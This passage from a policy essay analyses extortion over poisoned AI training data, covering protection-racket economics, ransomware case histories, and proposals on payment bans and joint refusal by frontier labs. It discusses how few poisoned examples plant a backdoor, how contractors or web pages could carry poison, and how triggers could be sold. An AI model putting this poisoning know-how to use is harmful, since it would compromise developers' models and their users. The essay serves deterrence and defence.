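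| Force to punish impostors | Can find them and hurt them | Can't find them | Can disprove false claims about its own data |

Lack of control over other attackers is the biggest problem for a poisoner on the open web. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of poisoning a developer's next model, and that this would cost the developer $2 million however many of them succeeded. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

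1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the developer pays one group to stop, nine are left:

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

That payment is worth at most about $63,000 to the developer, whereas protection against all ten would be worth about $800,000. If news of the payment attracts one new group as capable as the one that stopped, the developer gains nothing.

*The Market for Extortions* studies gangs that protect their victims, as the Mafia does, but compete for them. Extra gangs can create more demand for protection, but they also crowd the market. Poisoners would create demand in the same way, and activists such as Poison Fountain already do so for free. But the developer would want data that nobody has poisoned, and no poisoner could supply that while others were also poisoning.

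Regular payments would also be hard to enforce and risky to collect. A shopkeeper sees the collector every week and soon hears what happened to the neighbour who refused. A poisoner's retaliation might take months to reach a finished model, if it ever did, so he couldn't easily punish one missed payment. Each payment would give the police another chance to catch him. If the risk of capture is 1% per payment, it reaches about 30% over three years of monthly payments.

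An outsider also knows too little about the developer to set a regular fee, whereas Schelling's gang could watch customers coming and going.

Impostors are a problem for any successful racket. Gambetta treats a mafioso's reputation as something like a trademark, which lets the mafioso collect money without using violence each time. Anyone who borrows the name can collect too, so its real owner has to find and punish impostors. Data poisoners would attract imitators like those who sent letters in the name of the ransomware gang BianLian. The poisoners couldn't easily trace an anonymous email, and the developer would soon get demands for payment from several people using the same name.

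Developers can also switch data sources more easily than shops can move. They can stop collecting from a website, change data suppliers or use older web data. Unlike a bookmaker, a developer can normally call the police. But one that had trained its model on pirated books might hesitate to let investigators look through its data, which would make it more like the victims Schelling described.

### If the criminal controls a data supplier

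Someone who controls the data a supplier ships could keep a promise to stop poisoning it. He could also use the supplier's quality checks to keep out other people's poison. That would be real protection in Gambetta's sense, although an honest supplier should include it in the price.

He would control only that supplier's data. A developer that paid him would still have to worry about poisoned data from the web, and if it became suspicious it could stop using the supplier, as Meta did when it paused its work with Mercor. The owner of a large supplier would also be risking a legal income much larger than a few ransoms would bring. Mercor's revenue, for example, is reportedly running at about $2 billion a year.

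A gang with people among the contractors has less to lose. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, 90 of the 4,500 examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If 100 contractors had each written an equal share of the examples, two of them could have written all 90, though later training might still have suppressed the backdoor.

Such a gang would probably do better to demand money from the supplier than from the developer. The supplier has a regular income, needs its customers' trust and can't easily start again under another name. It might pay a monthly fee to avoid telling several developers that their data was suspect. But a supplier usually knows who its contractors are and pays them through traceable accounts, so once it suspected a group, it could stop giving them work and have other people check what they had written.

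Control of a public dataset would be less useful. Its maintainer could poison the next version, but developers who have downloaded the current one can keep using it. If the maintainer asked for regular payments, somebody else could publish a copy of the last clean version.

### The company that attacked its own market

The people who created Mirai came close to running a protection racket online. Mirai was malicious software that took over hundreds of thousands of poorly secured routers, cameras and video recorders in 2016. Its creators used these devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites went offline. Two of them, Paras Jha and Josiah White, also owned ProTraf Solutions, a company that defended customers against such floods. According to Krebs on Security (2017), they would attack an organisation and then either demand money to stop or try to sell it protection.

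Many of their targets were servers for the computer game *Minecraft*. According to an earlier investigation by Krebs on Security, a large server could earn its owner more than $50,000 a month, and players who found it offline would quickly go elsewhere, perhaps for good. Robert Coelho, of the rival protection company ProxyPipe, said that ProTraf's owners repeatedly knocked his company offline in 2015, before Mirai existed, and that many of his most lucrative customers then moved to ProTraf. ProxyPipe had told its customers who it thought was responsible, but some didn't care because they were losing money every day.

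Coelho was a competitor, so he had an interest in blaming ProTraf. But Jha later pleaded guilty to attacking Rutgers University, where he had been a student. During those attacks, the culprit publicly urged the university to buy protection. PBS reports that the group apparently built Mirai to bring down competitors' servers, hoping to attract players to its own server or customers to Jha's protection service. The plea agreement, quoted by CyberTalk (2017), also mentions grudges as a motive, and the court documents describe plans to rent out the network of hijacked devices and extort hosting companies.

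For a time, Mirai's creators had considerable control over other attackers. Their program removed a rival called Qbot from the devices it took over and kept Qbot from returning. But at the end of September 2016, Jha published Mirai's code. He wanted an innocent explanation in case the police found it on his computers, according to court documents quoted by Vice. Within days, several groups were using Mirai to fight over the same devices, and dozens of copies followed.

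A data poisoner would have even less control than a criminal who hijacks a camera, who can at least lock other criminals out of it, because publishing one poisoned web page doesn't stop anyone else from publishing another.

Mirai's creators may not have made much from protection. The income they admitted to, about 200 bitcoin (then worth just over $180,000), came from a related scheme that used hijacked devices to fake clicks on advertisements. Krebs on Security reports that a court gave them probation, community service and fines in 2018, after they helped the government with other cases.

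A company that criminals have broken into can be hard to distinguish from a racketeer. Krebs on Security (2026) found that an attacker had used the systems of Huge Networks, a Brazilian company that sells protection against floods of traffic, to attack small internet providers in Brazil. The attack programs used the chief executive's private login keys. He said that intruders had stolen the keys and that a competitor was probably behind the attacks, and he denied attacking anyone to sell protection. A criminal could similarly publish poisoned pages from the account of a firm that removes data poison, making the firm look responsible.

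ProTraf's customers could see whether their servers stayed online, but a developer that hires someone to remove a backdoor may see no difference in its model. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that even after paying, the buyer can't easily judge whether he needed it. Car repairs are the usual example. A seller who had planted the backdoor himself would also look very skilled, since he would quickly find a trigger that the developer's own staff had missed.

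### Recovery firms that paid the ransom

A remediation firm can profit dishonestly from damage it didn't cause. Dudley and Kao (2019), in *The Trade Secret*, investigated two American companies, Proven Data and MonsterCloud, that offered to recover files locked by ransomware. Proven Data promised to unlock them with the "latest technology". According to a former employee and an FBI affidavit, it paid the criminals for the decryption tools, and both companies charged substantial fees on top of the ransom.

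Fabian Wosar, a security researcher, tested such companies in December 2016. He wrote his own ransomware, infected one of his computers with it and asked several recovery firms for help, posing as a victim who didn't want to pay. He put a different code in each copy of the ransom note so that he could tell which firm was replying. The firms said they could unlock the files. Soon afterwards, anonymous offers to pay arrived at the email accounts he had created for the imaginary criminal, and he traced them to firms including Proven Data and MonsterCloud. In 2019 he caught another firm, Red Mosquito, with a similar trick, as ProPublica reported.

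Some criminals came to value the middlemen. Proven Data's former employee said the attackers behind the SamSam ransomware extended deadlines for the company and eventually recommended it to victims. The payment page for another strain, GandCrab, had a box where recovery firms could enter a discount code they had earned by paying an earlier ransom.

Proven Data's chief executive denied any close relationship with the SamSam attackers. He said the company had paid them at its clients' direction and was now completely open about whether it would pay a ransom. MonsterCloud's chief executive called its methods a trade secret and said it didn't mislead clients. When the article appeared, US law didn't prohibit paying ransoms, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, hadn't cited either company. Other firms, including Coveware, told clients openly that they would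 negotiate and pay.

A similar firm could offer to find backdoors in AI models, buy the trigger from the poisoner and present it as the result of its own analysis. The developer would believe it had refused to pay a criminal, when it had paid him through a contractor. It might even be satisfied, because a working trigger makes the repair much easier. But the firm would become a regular customer of the poisoner, with good reasons to keep the purchase secret and to buy from him again for its next client.

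### Negotiators who worked for the gang

Victims have also hired people who were working for their attackers. Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of an American incident-response company. In 2023, while representing five victims, he secretly told the BlackCat gang how much their insurance would cover and how much they were prepared to pay. The gang paid him, and his employer didn't know, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026). The authorities seized $10 million of his assets, and a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison in July 2026. Officials estimated that he helped take more than $75 million from victims, according to Holt (2026) in *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*.

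Martino also attacked companies himself, with two other security professionals, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg. They rented BlackCat's software in return for 20% of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026). They collected about $1.2 million from one victim. The other four companies that Martin and Goldberg attacked seem to have paid nothing, judging from CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*. Martino appears to have profited much more from passing on clients' secrets than from carrying out attacks.

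The ransom-pricing model of Cartwright and colleagues shows why this information is valuable. In the example of firms that share a poisoned model, the one in ten with the most to lose would pay about $702,000 each, and the others about $35,000. A criminal who can't tell them apart does best to demand $702,000 from every firm, which earns him an average of about $70,000 per firm. If a corrupt adviser told him which firms would pay the higher price, he could charge the others $35,000 and raise his average to about $102,000.

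A consultant who investigates a poisoning claim would learn most of what an extortionist wants to know, such as whether the developer has a clean checkpoint, how long the repair will take and which customers might leave. The developer can limit the risk by having different people investigate and negotiate, and by not telling the negotiator the most it would pay. This might slow the negotiation, but it would have saved Martino's clients a good deal of money.

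Few people in this business become criminals, as far as anyone knows. But Ars Technica's *How to trade your $214,000 cybersecurity job for a jail cell* (2025) points out how tempting the work can be. Negotiators see large sums disappear into cryptocurrency, learn how vulnerable companies are, and discover they could rent the same software themselves.

### Uber's $100,000 "bug bounty"

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had obtained a large amount of its data, and demanded at least $100,000. They had used stolen passwords to get into its private code, where they found a key to records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The company also had them sign agreements falsely stating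 that they had not taken any data.

The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security at the time. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, didn't tell the commission about the theft. The public learned of it only a year later, after Uber had changed its chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. The two hackers pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion. They had tried to extort another company soon after Uber paid them.

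In this case it was mainly the victim that disguised the extortion as honest disclosure. A developer or data supplier might be tempted to do the same, because telling customers it had rewarded a researcher would sound much better than admitting it had paid someone who poisoned its data.

### Telling disclosure from extortion

An honest researcher who finds a backdoor and a criminal who planted it both have essentially the trigger to sell. Three questions help to tell them apart.

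| Case | When did they set the fee? | What would refusal bring? | Who caused the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a bounty programme | Before the researcher looked | Perhaps publication, on a date that payment doesn't affect | The company |
| Unsolicited report that asks for a reward | After the discovery | Nothing, or publication as above | The company or a third party |
| Uber's hackers, 2016 | After the theft | Possible release of the data | Uber left a key in its code, and the hackers used it to take the data |
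| ProTraf's owners | After their attack | More attacks | The sellers |
| Poisoner posing as a specialist | After planting the backdoor | Continued danger, or sale of the trigger | The seller |

The most useful of the three is what happens if the developer refuses to pay. Many security researchers give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. They will publish whether or not the company pays, though the deadline can feel like a threat. An extortionist offers to stay silent for money. A developer that is unsure can ask what the person will do if it pays nothing, and whether payment would change that.

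The timing of the fee is weaker evidence, because it depends partly on the developer. If the developer has published no terms, even an honest researcher can only bring up payment after finding something. He has good reason to do so before giving details, since a company that already knows the trigger has little reason to pay for it. A criminal who wants to prove his claim has the same problem. The honest researcher can solve it with a contract or a bounty platform that both sides trust, which does legally what Gambetta's third man did for the breeder and the butcher.

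A large fee doesn't by itself show that a researcher is extorting a developer. Suppose a search for a backdoor takes three weeks of skilled work at $100 an hour, or $12,000, and one search in four finds something. The researcher then needs $48,000 per discovery to be paid for all his time. Asking for that much isn't extortion, and developers that expect such work for free will probably get less of it.

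Whoever caused a fault shouldn't profit from it, but Uber's hackers would have passed this test, because they didn't leave the key in the code. The rule is also hard to apply to text from the open web, because an anonymous page could belong to the person who reports it. Someone could poison the web, wait for a model to learn the backdoor and then claim a bounty without making any threat. If the bounty were $20,000 and each attempt cost $500, they would make money as long as more than one attempt in 40 succeeded. Bounty terms should exclude faults that the claimant planted and require claimants to explain how they found the fault they're reporting.

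Researchers who study poisoning can avoid suspicion by working only on their own models or on archived copies of web pages, as Gaperon's makers and Graf and colleagues did. A researcher who poisoned live pages to prove a point, then charged developers for a list of those pages, would be taking money to help undo harm he had caused, whatever his intentions.

A developer could adapt Wosar's trick to test a firm that sells backdoor removal. It would make ten copies of a small model, toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a backdoor, and ask the firm which copies have one. No outside poisoner knows these triggers, so the firm can't buy them. If it can only guess, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. An honest firm will make some mistakes, since current scanners miss some backdoors, but it should do clearly better than chance. The developer should also plant more than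 one kind of backdoor, because a scanner that finds backdoors that produce a fixed sentence may miss one that makes the model write insecure code.

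## Would a ban on payment stop it?

A payment ban would probably discourage serious extortion attempts against the largest AI developers. It would do less to deter bluffs, which cost almost nothing to send, and it could ruin a small firm that has no other way to repair its model. None of the main payment rules in force in December 2026 clearly prohibits a private developer from paying someone who has poisoned its data, unless that person is under sanctions. The few frontier laboratories might get much of the benefit of a ban by publicly agreeing not to pay.

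### The harm a payment does to others

The case for a ban is that one victim's payment harms others by financing and encouraging further attacks, an effect called the payment externality. In an interview for the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers*, the economist Debabrata Dey explains that a company that pays encourages hackers to attack it again and to attack everyone else.

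Suppose a developer pays an extortionist $21,000, and the payment raises the chance of a $2 million attack next year by one percentage point for the payer and for each of four other developers. The expected extra harm is $100,000, but the payer bears only $20,000 of it. A developer that thinks only of itself will ignore the other $80,000.

The first payment could do the most harm. No criminal is publicly known to have made money from poisoned training data, so an extortionist has little reason to spend months trying it. News of one large payment would change that. A secret payment would attract fewer imitators, but it would still fund another attempt.

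Dey and Lahiri, in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021), modelled two firms that face ransomware attacks again and again. A firm under attack either pays a ransom r or refuses and loses a larger sum c. Each firm's chance of suffering an attack depends on n, the number of firms that paid last time:

β(1 + nα)

Here β is the chance of attack if nobody paid, and α is the proportion by which each payment raises it. The extra cost of refusing, as a share of the ransom, is γ = (c − r)/r. If δ is the present value of a dollar in the next period, a ban reduces the two firms' combined losses only when:

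αβδ/(1 − αβδ) < γ < 2αβδ/(1 − 2αβδ)

The paper's charts set β at 10% and δ at 0.9. With those values, and if one payment doubles the chance of attack (α = 1), a ban helps when refusing costs between about 10% and 22% more than paying. If refusing costs less, both firms refuse anyway to protect themselves. If it costs more, paying is cheaper for both even after counting all the extra attacks, so a ban leaves them worse off.

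In most of the range where a ban helps, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by paying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither paid. They can't solve this by punishing each other for paying, because they pay in secret.

Real ransomware victims can fall far outside the range. Atlanta refused to pay a $51,000 ransom in 2018 and spent $17 million rebuilding its systems, more than 300 times the ransom. But the model includes only two firms, and the case for a ban gets stronger as the number of other potential victims grows.

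### Taxes, subsidies and a criminal who adapts

The 2021 paper suggested that a government could tax ransom payments or compensate firms that refuse to pay, instead of banning payment. Dey and Lahiri (2025), in *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, revisited this question with a model of several firms and found that taxes and subsidies can make a complete ban unnecessary if the attacker doesn't adapt. But an attacker who does adapt may make victims more likely to pay, and a ban may then be the only remedy.

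A tax can fail because the criminal lowers his price. Suppose a developer would spend at most $21,000 to end a threat, and the government taxes ransoms at 50%. The criminal can ask for $14,000, a third less than he could get without the tax, and the developer will still pay it, plus $7,000 in tax.

A subsidy can even increase the number of victims who pay. In the earlier example of firms that share a poisoned model, the criminal earns most by demanding $702,000, which only the one firm in ten with $2 million at stake will pay. If the government covers 60% of that loss for firms that refuse, they have only $800,000 at stake and will pay at most $281,000. Demanding that much would bring in an average of about $28,000 per firm, so the criminal earns more by demanding $35,000, which every firm will pay. His income is half what it was without the subsidy, but ten times as many firms pay.

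A ban has the advantage that a criminal can't make the payment legal by lowering the price. But if the only penalty is a fine, a cynical victim may treat the ban as another tax. If one illegal payment in ten comes to light, a $200,000 fine adds $20,000 to the expected cost of paying. A developer willing to spend only $21,000 could then offer the criminal just $1,000. Deterring a frontier laboratory prepared to pay $1.5 million, the upper limit in the earlier worst case, would take a fine of about $15 million.

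Few executives would calculate so coldly, especially if they could be prosecuted themselves. The conviction of Uber's security chief for concealing a data theft shows that disguising a payment can be riskier for the person who arranges it than for the company.

### What people did in an experiment

In *Coping with Digital Extortion*, Chen, Wang and Lang tested penalties and appeals on volunteers recruited online in the United States. Each group had one attacker and two defenders, who played 30 rounds for small sums of real money. Each defender had data worth 100 points and could spend 30 on security, which reduced the chance of a successful attack from 80% to 30%. The attacker could either attack and demand a ransom or take a guaranteed 40 points.

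Without intervention, defenders paid about half the time, and the average demand was 66 points. When defenders got a message that they should not pay because paying would encourage future attacks, the payment rate fell to 32% and the average demand to 53 points. Telling them that 62% of earlier defenders had refused also lowered demands but had no clear effect on the payment rate.

A penalty of 15 points for paying had much the same effect as the tax in the example above. Attackers asked for less, while the rates of attack and payment did not change detectably. Jingguo Wang, one of the researchers, said in the University of Texas at Arlington's *Business professors study ideal responses to ransomware attacks* (2021) that for a business, there is almost always a ransom at which paying costs about the same as refusing.

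The experiment didn't test an outright ban, because a defender could pay the ransom and accept the penalty. The stakes were also tiny, and nobody risked a criminal record. But the result suggests that a small fine would mainly make ransoms cheaper. The appeal did more than the fine to stop people paying, though neither clearly reduced attacks.

### Italy's kidnapping law and the American state bans

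Italy tried something close to a ban on ransoms in 1991, after gangs had kidnapped hundreds of people over two decades. A new law required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and close relatives, so the family couldn't raise the money. It also banned insurance against ransoms.

Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but it is hard to say how much of that decline the law caused, because kidnappings had been falling since the late 1970s and the police had become better at finding the gangs. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police and borrow from friends, so official figures may exaggerate the decline.

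A government couldn't easily copy this for companies. Freezing a developer's bank accounts would stop it from paying its staff and suppliers, and might do more damage than the extortionist would.

In the United States, North Carolina and Florida banned ransom payments by public bodies in 2022. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions. Florida also forbids its agencies, counties and municipalities from complying with a ransom demand in any other way, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*.

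A North Carolina official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban govt ransomware payments* said that the state's ban on government ransomware payments discourages attackers and spares victims the decision of whether to pay. The second benefit is more certain. Another official told Government Technology that ruling out negotiation lets victims concentrate on restoring their services.

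No published study seems to measure whether either law reduced attacks. An effect would be hard to detect even in a good study, because criminals often choose victims by looking for weak security and may not know the local law. In May 2025, three years after North Carolina's ban, school districts in the state were among those that received demands over data stolen from PowerSchool.

Jen Ellis, who helped lead an international group of ransomware experts, argued in Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges* that separate state bans were unlikely to make much difference. A criminal who loses a few possible payers in one state still has thousands elsewhere. A ban that covered every frontier AI developer would make more difference, because there are so few of them.

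### The rules in December 2026

The United Kingdom is preparing a much broader ban. On 3 December 2026, the government announced that it would stop public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the measures will go into the National Security Bill, so they are not yet law. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites BBC reporting that the ban will also cover demands that involve only stolen data, and that organisations that break it could face fines.

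The plan has become weaker since the Home Office consulted on it in January 2025. Under the original plan, victims outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments to people under sanctions. The new plan omits this requirement. Medium and large organisations would instead have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment only after making it, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

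Most AI developers would be outside the UK ban. A developer that runs large data centres might count as critical infrastructure, and a public hospital that adapts a model would probably count as a public body. But the Cabinet Office describes ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals data, and someone who puts poisoned text on a public web page does neither. Unless the bill defines the crime more broadly, even the hospital might be free to pay the extortionist.

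North Carolina's law may have the same gap. CPO Magazine points out that the law concerns encrypted data and may not cover other kinds of extortion. Lawmakers who want to cover poisoning should define the offence by the demand for payment, whatever the criminal did or claims to have done to the data.

Australia doesn't generally ban ransom payments, but since May 2025 it has required many businesses to report them within 72 hours. The duty applies to businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million and to some operators of critical infrastructure. It covers other benefits as well as money, and payments that someone else makes on the victim's behalf. A developer that does business in Australia could easily meet the turnover test, but it is less clear whether poisoned data collected from the open web would count as a cyber security incident under the law.

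US sanctions rules reach private developers more directly. McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware* describes them as the main legal obstacle to paying a ransom. The Treasury can penalise an American company for paying a sanctioned criminal even if the company didn't know who he was. Paying a poisoner who has never appeared on a sanctions list would not breach the rules, though, and a developer would not know whether an anonymous poisoner was on one. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but its authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026, as Martin reports.

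In 2023, dozens of countries in the US-led International Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms. The declaration has no penalties and doesn't bind companies.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover a private AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment ban | Announced, but not yet law | Only one that counts as critical infrastructure, and perhaps not for poisoning |
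| North Carolina and Florida bans | In force since 2022 | No |
| Australian duty to report payments | In force since May 2025 | Often, if the poisoning counts as a cyber incident, but it may still pay |
| US sanctions | In force | Yes, if the recipient is under sanctions |
| International pledge of 2023 | Not binding | No |

### Hidden payments, ruined victims and tests of resolve

A ban can lead firms to pay in secret. Dey and Lahiri warned in 2021 that criminals already received ransoms in cryptocurrency, often in several parts and through a chain of accounts. A desperate firm could pay the same way without disclosing it. The criminal could then extort the firm again by threatening to report the illegal payment.

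Still, a large company can't easily pay a ransom without involving other people. Its lawyers, bank, insurer and outside negotiators would all have reasons to refuse, and any of them might report it. Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform* says that respondents to the UK consultation worried that financial institutions could be liable for processing a payment later found to be illegal.

The same respondents feared that a ban would punish victims a second time. Atlanta could survive a $17 million bill, but a small company might not. A government can soften the effect by paying for repairs or granting waivers. Britain plans to spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use official cyber-security services. Government Technology reports that US federal officials once considered banning most extortion payments, with waivers for some victims.

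Waivers can encourage worse attacks, because criminals can see how much damage they need to do for a victim to be allowed to pay. If a hospital can get permission to pay when patients are in danger, an attacker has a reason to endanger them. Criminals may also test a new ban by being especially cruel to the first victims. In 1997, kidnappers cut off part of the ear of the Italian businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini while his family's assets were frozen, and eventually received a ransom.

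A government could more easily hold to a ban on payment when an AI model has been poisoned than in a ransomware attack. The developer still has its files and can usually withdraw the model or go back to an older one, so few people would be in immediate danger. The exception would be a model that hospitals or other essential services can't quickly replace. Those customers should keep a substitute ready whether or not there is a ban.

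The British plan also makes it harder for criminals to know which organisations are banned from paying, because the government will privately tell organisations if it classes them as critical infrastructure but won't publish the full list. Attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay may send the demand anyway. A spokesperson didn't answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter them.

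Others may move on to victims outside the ban. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion article, predicts that a partial ban would send criminals towards private companies, suppliers and small firms with weaker defences. Zorz reports that participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a British defence think tank, thought British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world total, so a British ban would do little to reduce the gangs' income.

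The second objection is weaker for frontier AI, because many of the leading developers are in the United States and China. An American ban alone would remove a large share of the richest potential payers. The first objection is stronger, because frontier laboratories buy data from suppliers and publish models that small firms adapt, and a criminal could extort those suppliers or small firms instead.

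Even if a law bans payment, it should not forbid victims to talk to the extortionist. North Carolina forbids this, and the law firm Connell Foley objects that communication can reveal the nature of a threat and buy time to improve defences. Communication matters even more in poisoning cases, because if the criminal describes the hidden behaviour, the developer may be able to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, using the dummy-backdoor method that Iwahana's team tested.

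### Could the frontier laboratories refuse together?

A joint refusal by frontier developers is more likely to work than one by ordinary companies. If there are five likely victims, each bears about a fifth of the extra risk its own payment creates, but if there are 500, each bears almost none of it and has little selfish reason to care. Frontier developers can also expect many more demands, so each benefits directly from a reputation for refusing.

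The model in Dey and Lahiri's 2021 paper supports this, although they worked it out for only two firms. With N firms that all face the same risk, the same algebra gives a new upper limit on the extra cost of refusing at which a ban still helps:

Nαβδ/(1 − Nαβδ)

With the earlier values, this rises from 22% for two developers to 82% for five. Five developers would therefore benefit from refusing together even if refusing cost each up to 82% more than paying. But if the extra cost were above about 10%, a developer that expected the others to refuse would still be tempted to pay secretly.

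A promise not to pay is easier for a wealthy company to keep. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase publicly refused a $20 million demand over stolen customer data and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals. A frontier laboratory could afford a similar response.

Criminals would have to believe the promise not to pay, however. Developers could announce it before anyone receives a demand, require their boards to approve any exception, and let an outside auditor examine suspicious payments. Without an auditor, they couldn't see whether a rival had paid. They could also agree to share every trigger, document or web address that an extortionist reveals. A criminal who had poisoned five developers' training data with the same pages would then risk losing leverage over all five by giving evidence to one.

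A vague agreement to cooperate might achieve nothing. In one version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the two defenders could chat before deciding whether to invest in security, and this did not lower the payment rate. Only 27 of their messages, about 4%, mentioned paying ransoms, so the result is better evidence about unstructured conversation than about a specific promise that someone checks.

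Even a good agreement would not stop bluffs. Suppose each of five laboratories had a 15% chance of paying $1.5 million. A criminal who approached all five could expect about $1.1 million, which might justify months of work. If the agreement reduced the chance to 1%, he could expect only $75,000, and a genuine poisoner might decide that this wasn't worth the effort and the risk of arrest. A bluffer would still have good reason to try, because he would only have to send five emails. These figures overstate what a criminal could expect, since a laboratory would rarely face its worst-case repair bill, but the agreement would still deter poisoners more than bluffers if the payments were smaller.

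A voluntary agreement not to pay would also have advantages over a law. It could start immediately, cover developers in several countries and allow payment in a real emergency. But a new or struggling developer might not join, and members could leave when they most wanted to pay. A law could support it by making it an offence to break the agreement, though developers would have to accept fewer exceptions.

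### Small firms and data suppliers

A small firm that adapts someone else's model is much more like an ordinary ransomware victim. If paying $5,000 to learn the trigger would save it a $500,000 rebuild, refusing would cost an extra $495,000, or 99 times the ransom. That is far above any range in which a ban is the better policy under Dey and Lahiri's model. The firm may also have no legal team to explain what the ban covers, and a large fine could put it out of business.

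Hundreds of small firms may use the same poisoned model, and one working trigger could help them all repair it. A government could therefore allow a small firm to pay only if the firm immediately shared the trigger and any poisoned documents with the model's publisher and the other users. Suppose 200 firms use the model and one in five would pay $5,000. The criminal could earn $200,000 by selling to them separately, but perhaps only $5,000 if the first buyer had to share.

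The payment would still reward the attacker, who might demand more from the first buyer. But unlike an ordinary ransomware payment, it would also protect the other firms. It would be better still if the publisher or a public body offered to repair the model for free, so that nobody had to buy the trigger.

Data suppliers that pay for silence need stricter rules. A supplier that protects its reputation by paying a criminal to keep quiet about his claim of sabotage leaves its customers unknowingly training on data that may be poisoned. This harm is more direct than encouraging future attacks, and it justifies a ban on such payments even if the supplier might lose its business by telling the truth.

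Developers can act without waiting for a law by writing into their contracts that a supplier must tell them about any demand involving their data and may not pay without their consent. The largest laboratories buy enough data to insist on this. A supplier that broke the agreement would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its best customers, which may deter it more than a modest fine would. But it might conceal a demand because it expects to lose those customers for reporting one. Developers would get more honest reports if they promised to investigate before cancelling any work.

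### Payments that don't look like ransoms

A developer could evade a ban by calling the ransom a consultancy fee, a bug bounty or the price of a security audit. Uber and the file-recovery firms have already disguised ransom payments in similar ways. This would be especially easy with poisoned data, because the developer does receive technical information in return. An invoice for $21,000 of "model security testing" would hardly stand out in a frontier laboratory's accounts, and the trigger would look like the result of the test.

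An AI developer could also offer the extortionist something other than money, such as free computing time, access to a restricted model or a job. A law that covers only monetary ransoms might not apply to any of these. Australia's reporting duty would, because it covers any benefit given in response to the demand. Florida's ban also extends beyond payment to other ways of complying with a demand, but it applies only to public bodies.

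The same rules should cover middlemen. If a developer hires a firm to find a backdoor and that firm secretly buys the trigger, the developer may not have knowingly broken any promise. The developer's contract should forbid the firm from paying anyone who claims to have planted the backdoor, and require the firm to explain how it found the trigger. The law should make the firm liable if it pays anyway, and the developer liable if it knew about the payment or deliberately avoided asking.

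Rules this broad could catch honest researchers. Someone who finds a backdoor by testing a public model should be able to collect a reward without the developer fearing prosecution. The law could protect payments made through an independent bounty platform, or under terms the developer published before the discovery, provided the recipient has passed an identity check and isn't threatening to withhold or sell the trigger. Some criminals would still pass these checks with a false identity and a plausible story, but they would leave a name, an account and an explanation of how they found the backdoor, which investigators could examine.

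## What else would deter it?

Developers' preparation for repairing poisoned models would probably deter more poisoners than policing would, because a developer that can repair its model cheaply has little reason to pay a ransom. Criminal law already covers most demands for money over poisoned data, but police struggle to arrest extortionists who operate from abroad. Insurance could help deter extortion if it covers repairs, but it could encourage extortion if it covers ransoms.

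### Why firms prepare too little

In 1988 the economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler published a model of governments deciding how much to spend on preventing hostage-taking. Cartwright and colleagues adapted it to ransomware. The potential victim spends money on protection, and the criminal then decides whether to attack. He gains C if the attack succeeds and loses F if it fails, so he gives up only if the chance of failure is at least:

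C/(F + C)

Ransomware criminals and bluffers lose very little when an attempt fails, so only nearly perfect protection deters them. Suppose a successful demand would bring in $21,000 after expenses. A bluffer who loses $10 of his time on each failed email will keep trying unless he fails at least 99.95% of the time. But a poisoner who would lose $20,000 of work will give up if he expects to fail just over half the time. Any attempt that ends without payment is a failure for him, so a cheap repair deters him as well as a good filter does.

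Victims in this model choose either full protection or none if each extra dollar of protection stops more attacks than the last. If each extra dollar stops fewer, partial protection can make sense. In one of Cartwright and colleagues' examples, put into dollars, complete protection costs $1 million and $250,000 stops half of all attacks. A firm with $1 million at stake does best to spend $250,000, while a firm with more than $2 million at stake should buy complete protection.

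Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, studied backups, which don't prevent an attack but make it less costly. In their model, a victim pays a ransom r only if:

r ≤ L/b

L is the amount of data an attack could destroy, and b is the firm's backup effort, roughly how often it copies its data. A firm that would lose $100,000 of work with monthly backups would lose about $23,000 with weekly ones, and the criminal would have to lower his demand accordingly.

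However, a firm that expects to pay has little reason to make the effort. The best level of backup depends on what it plans to do:

Planning to pay: b = √(βA/k)

Planning to refuse: b = √(β(A + vL)/k)

A firm that plans to pay makes backups only to prepare for ordinary accidents, such as disk failures. If the chance of a successful attack is 50% and the loss from one would equal the loss from ordinary accidents, a firm that plans to refuse puts 22% more effort into backups.

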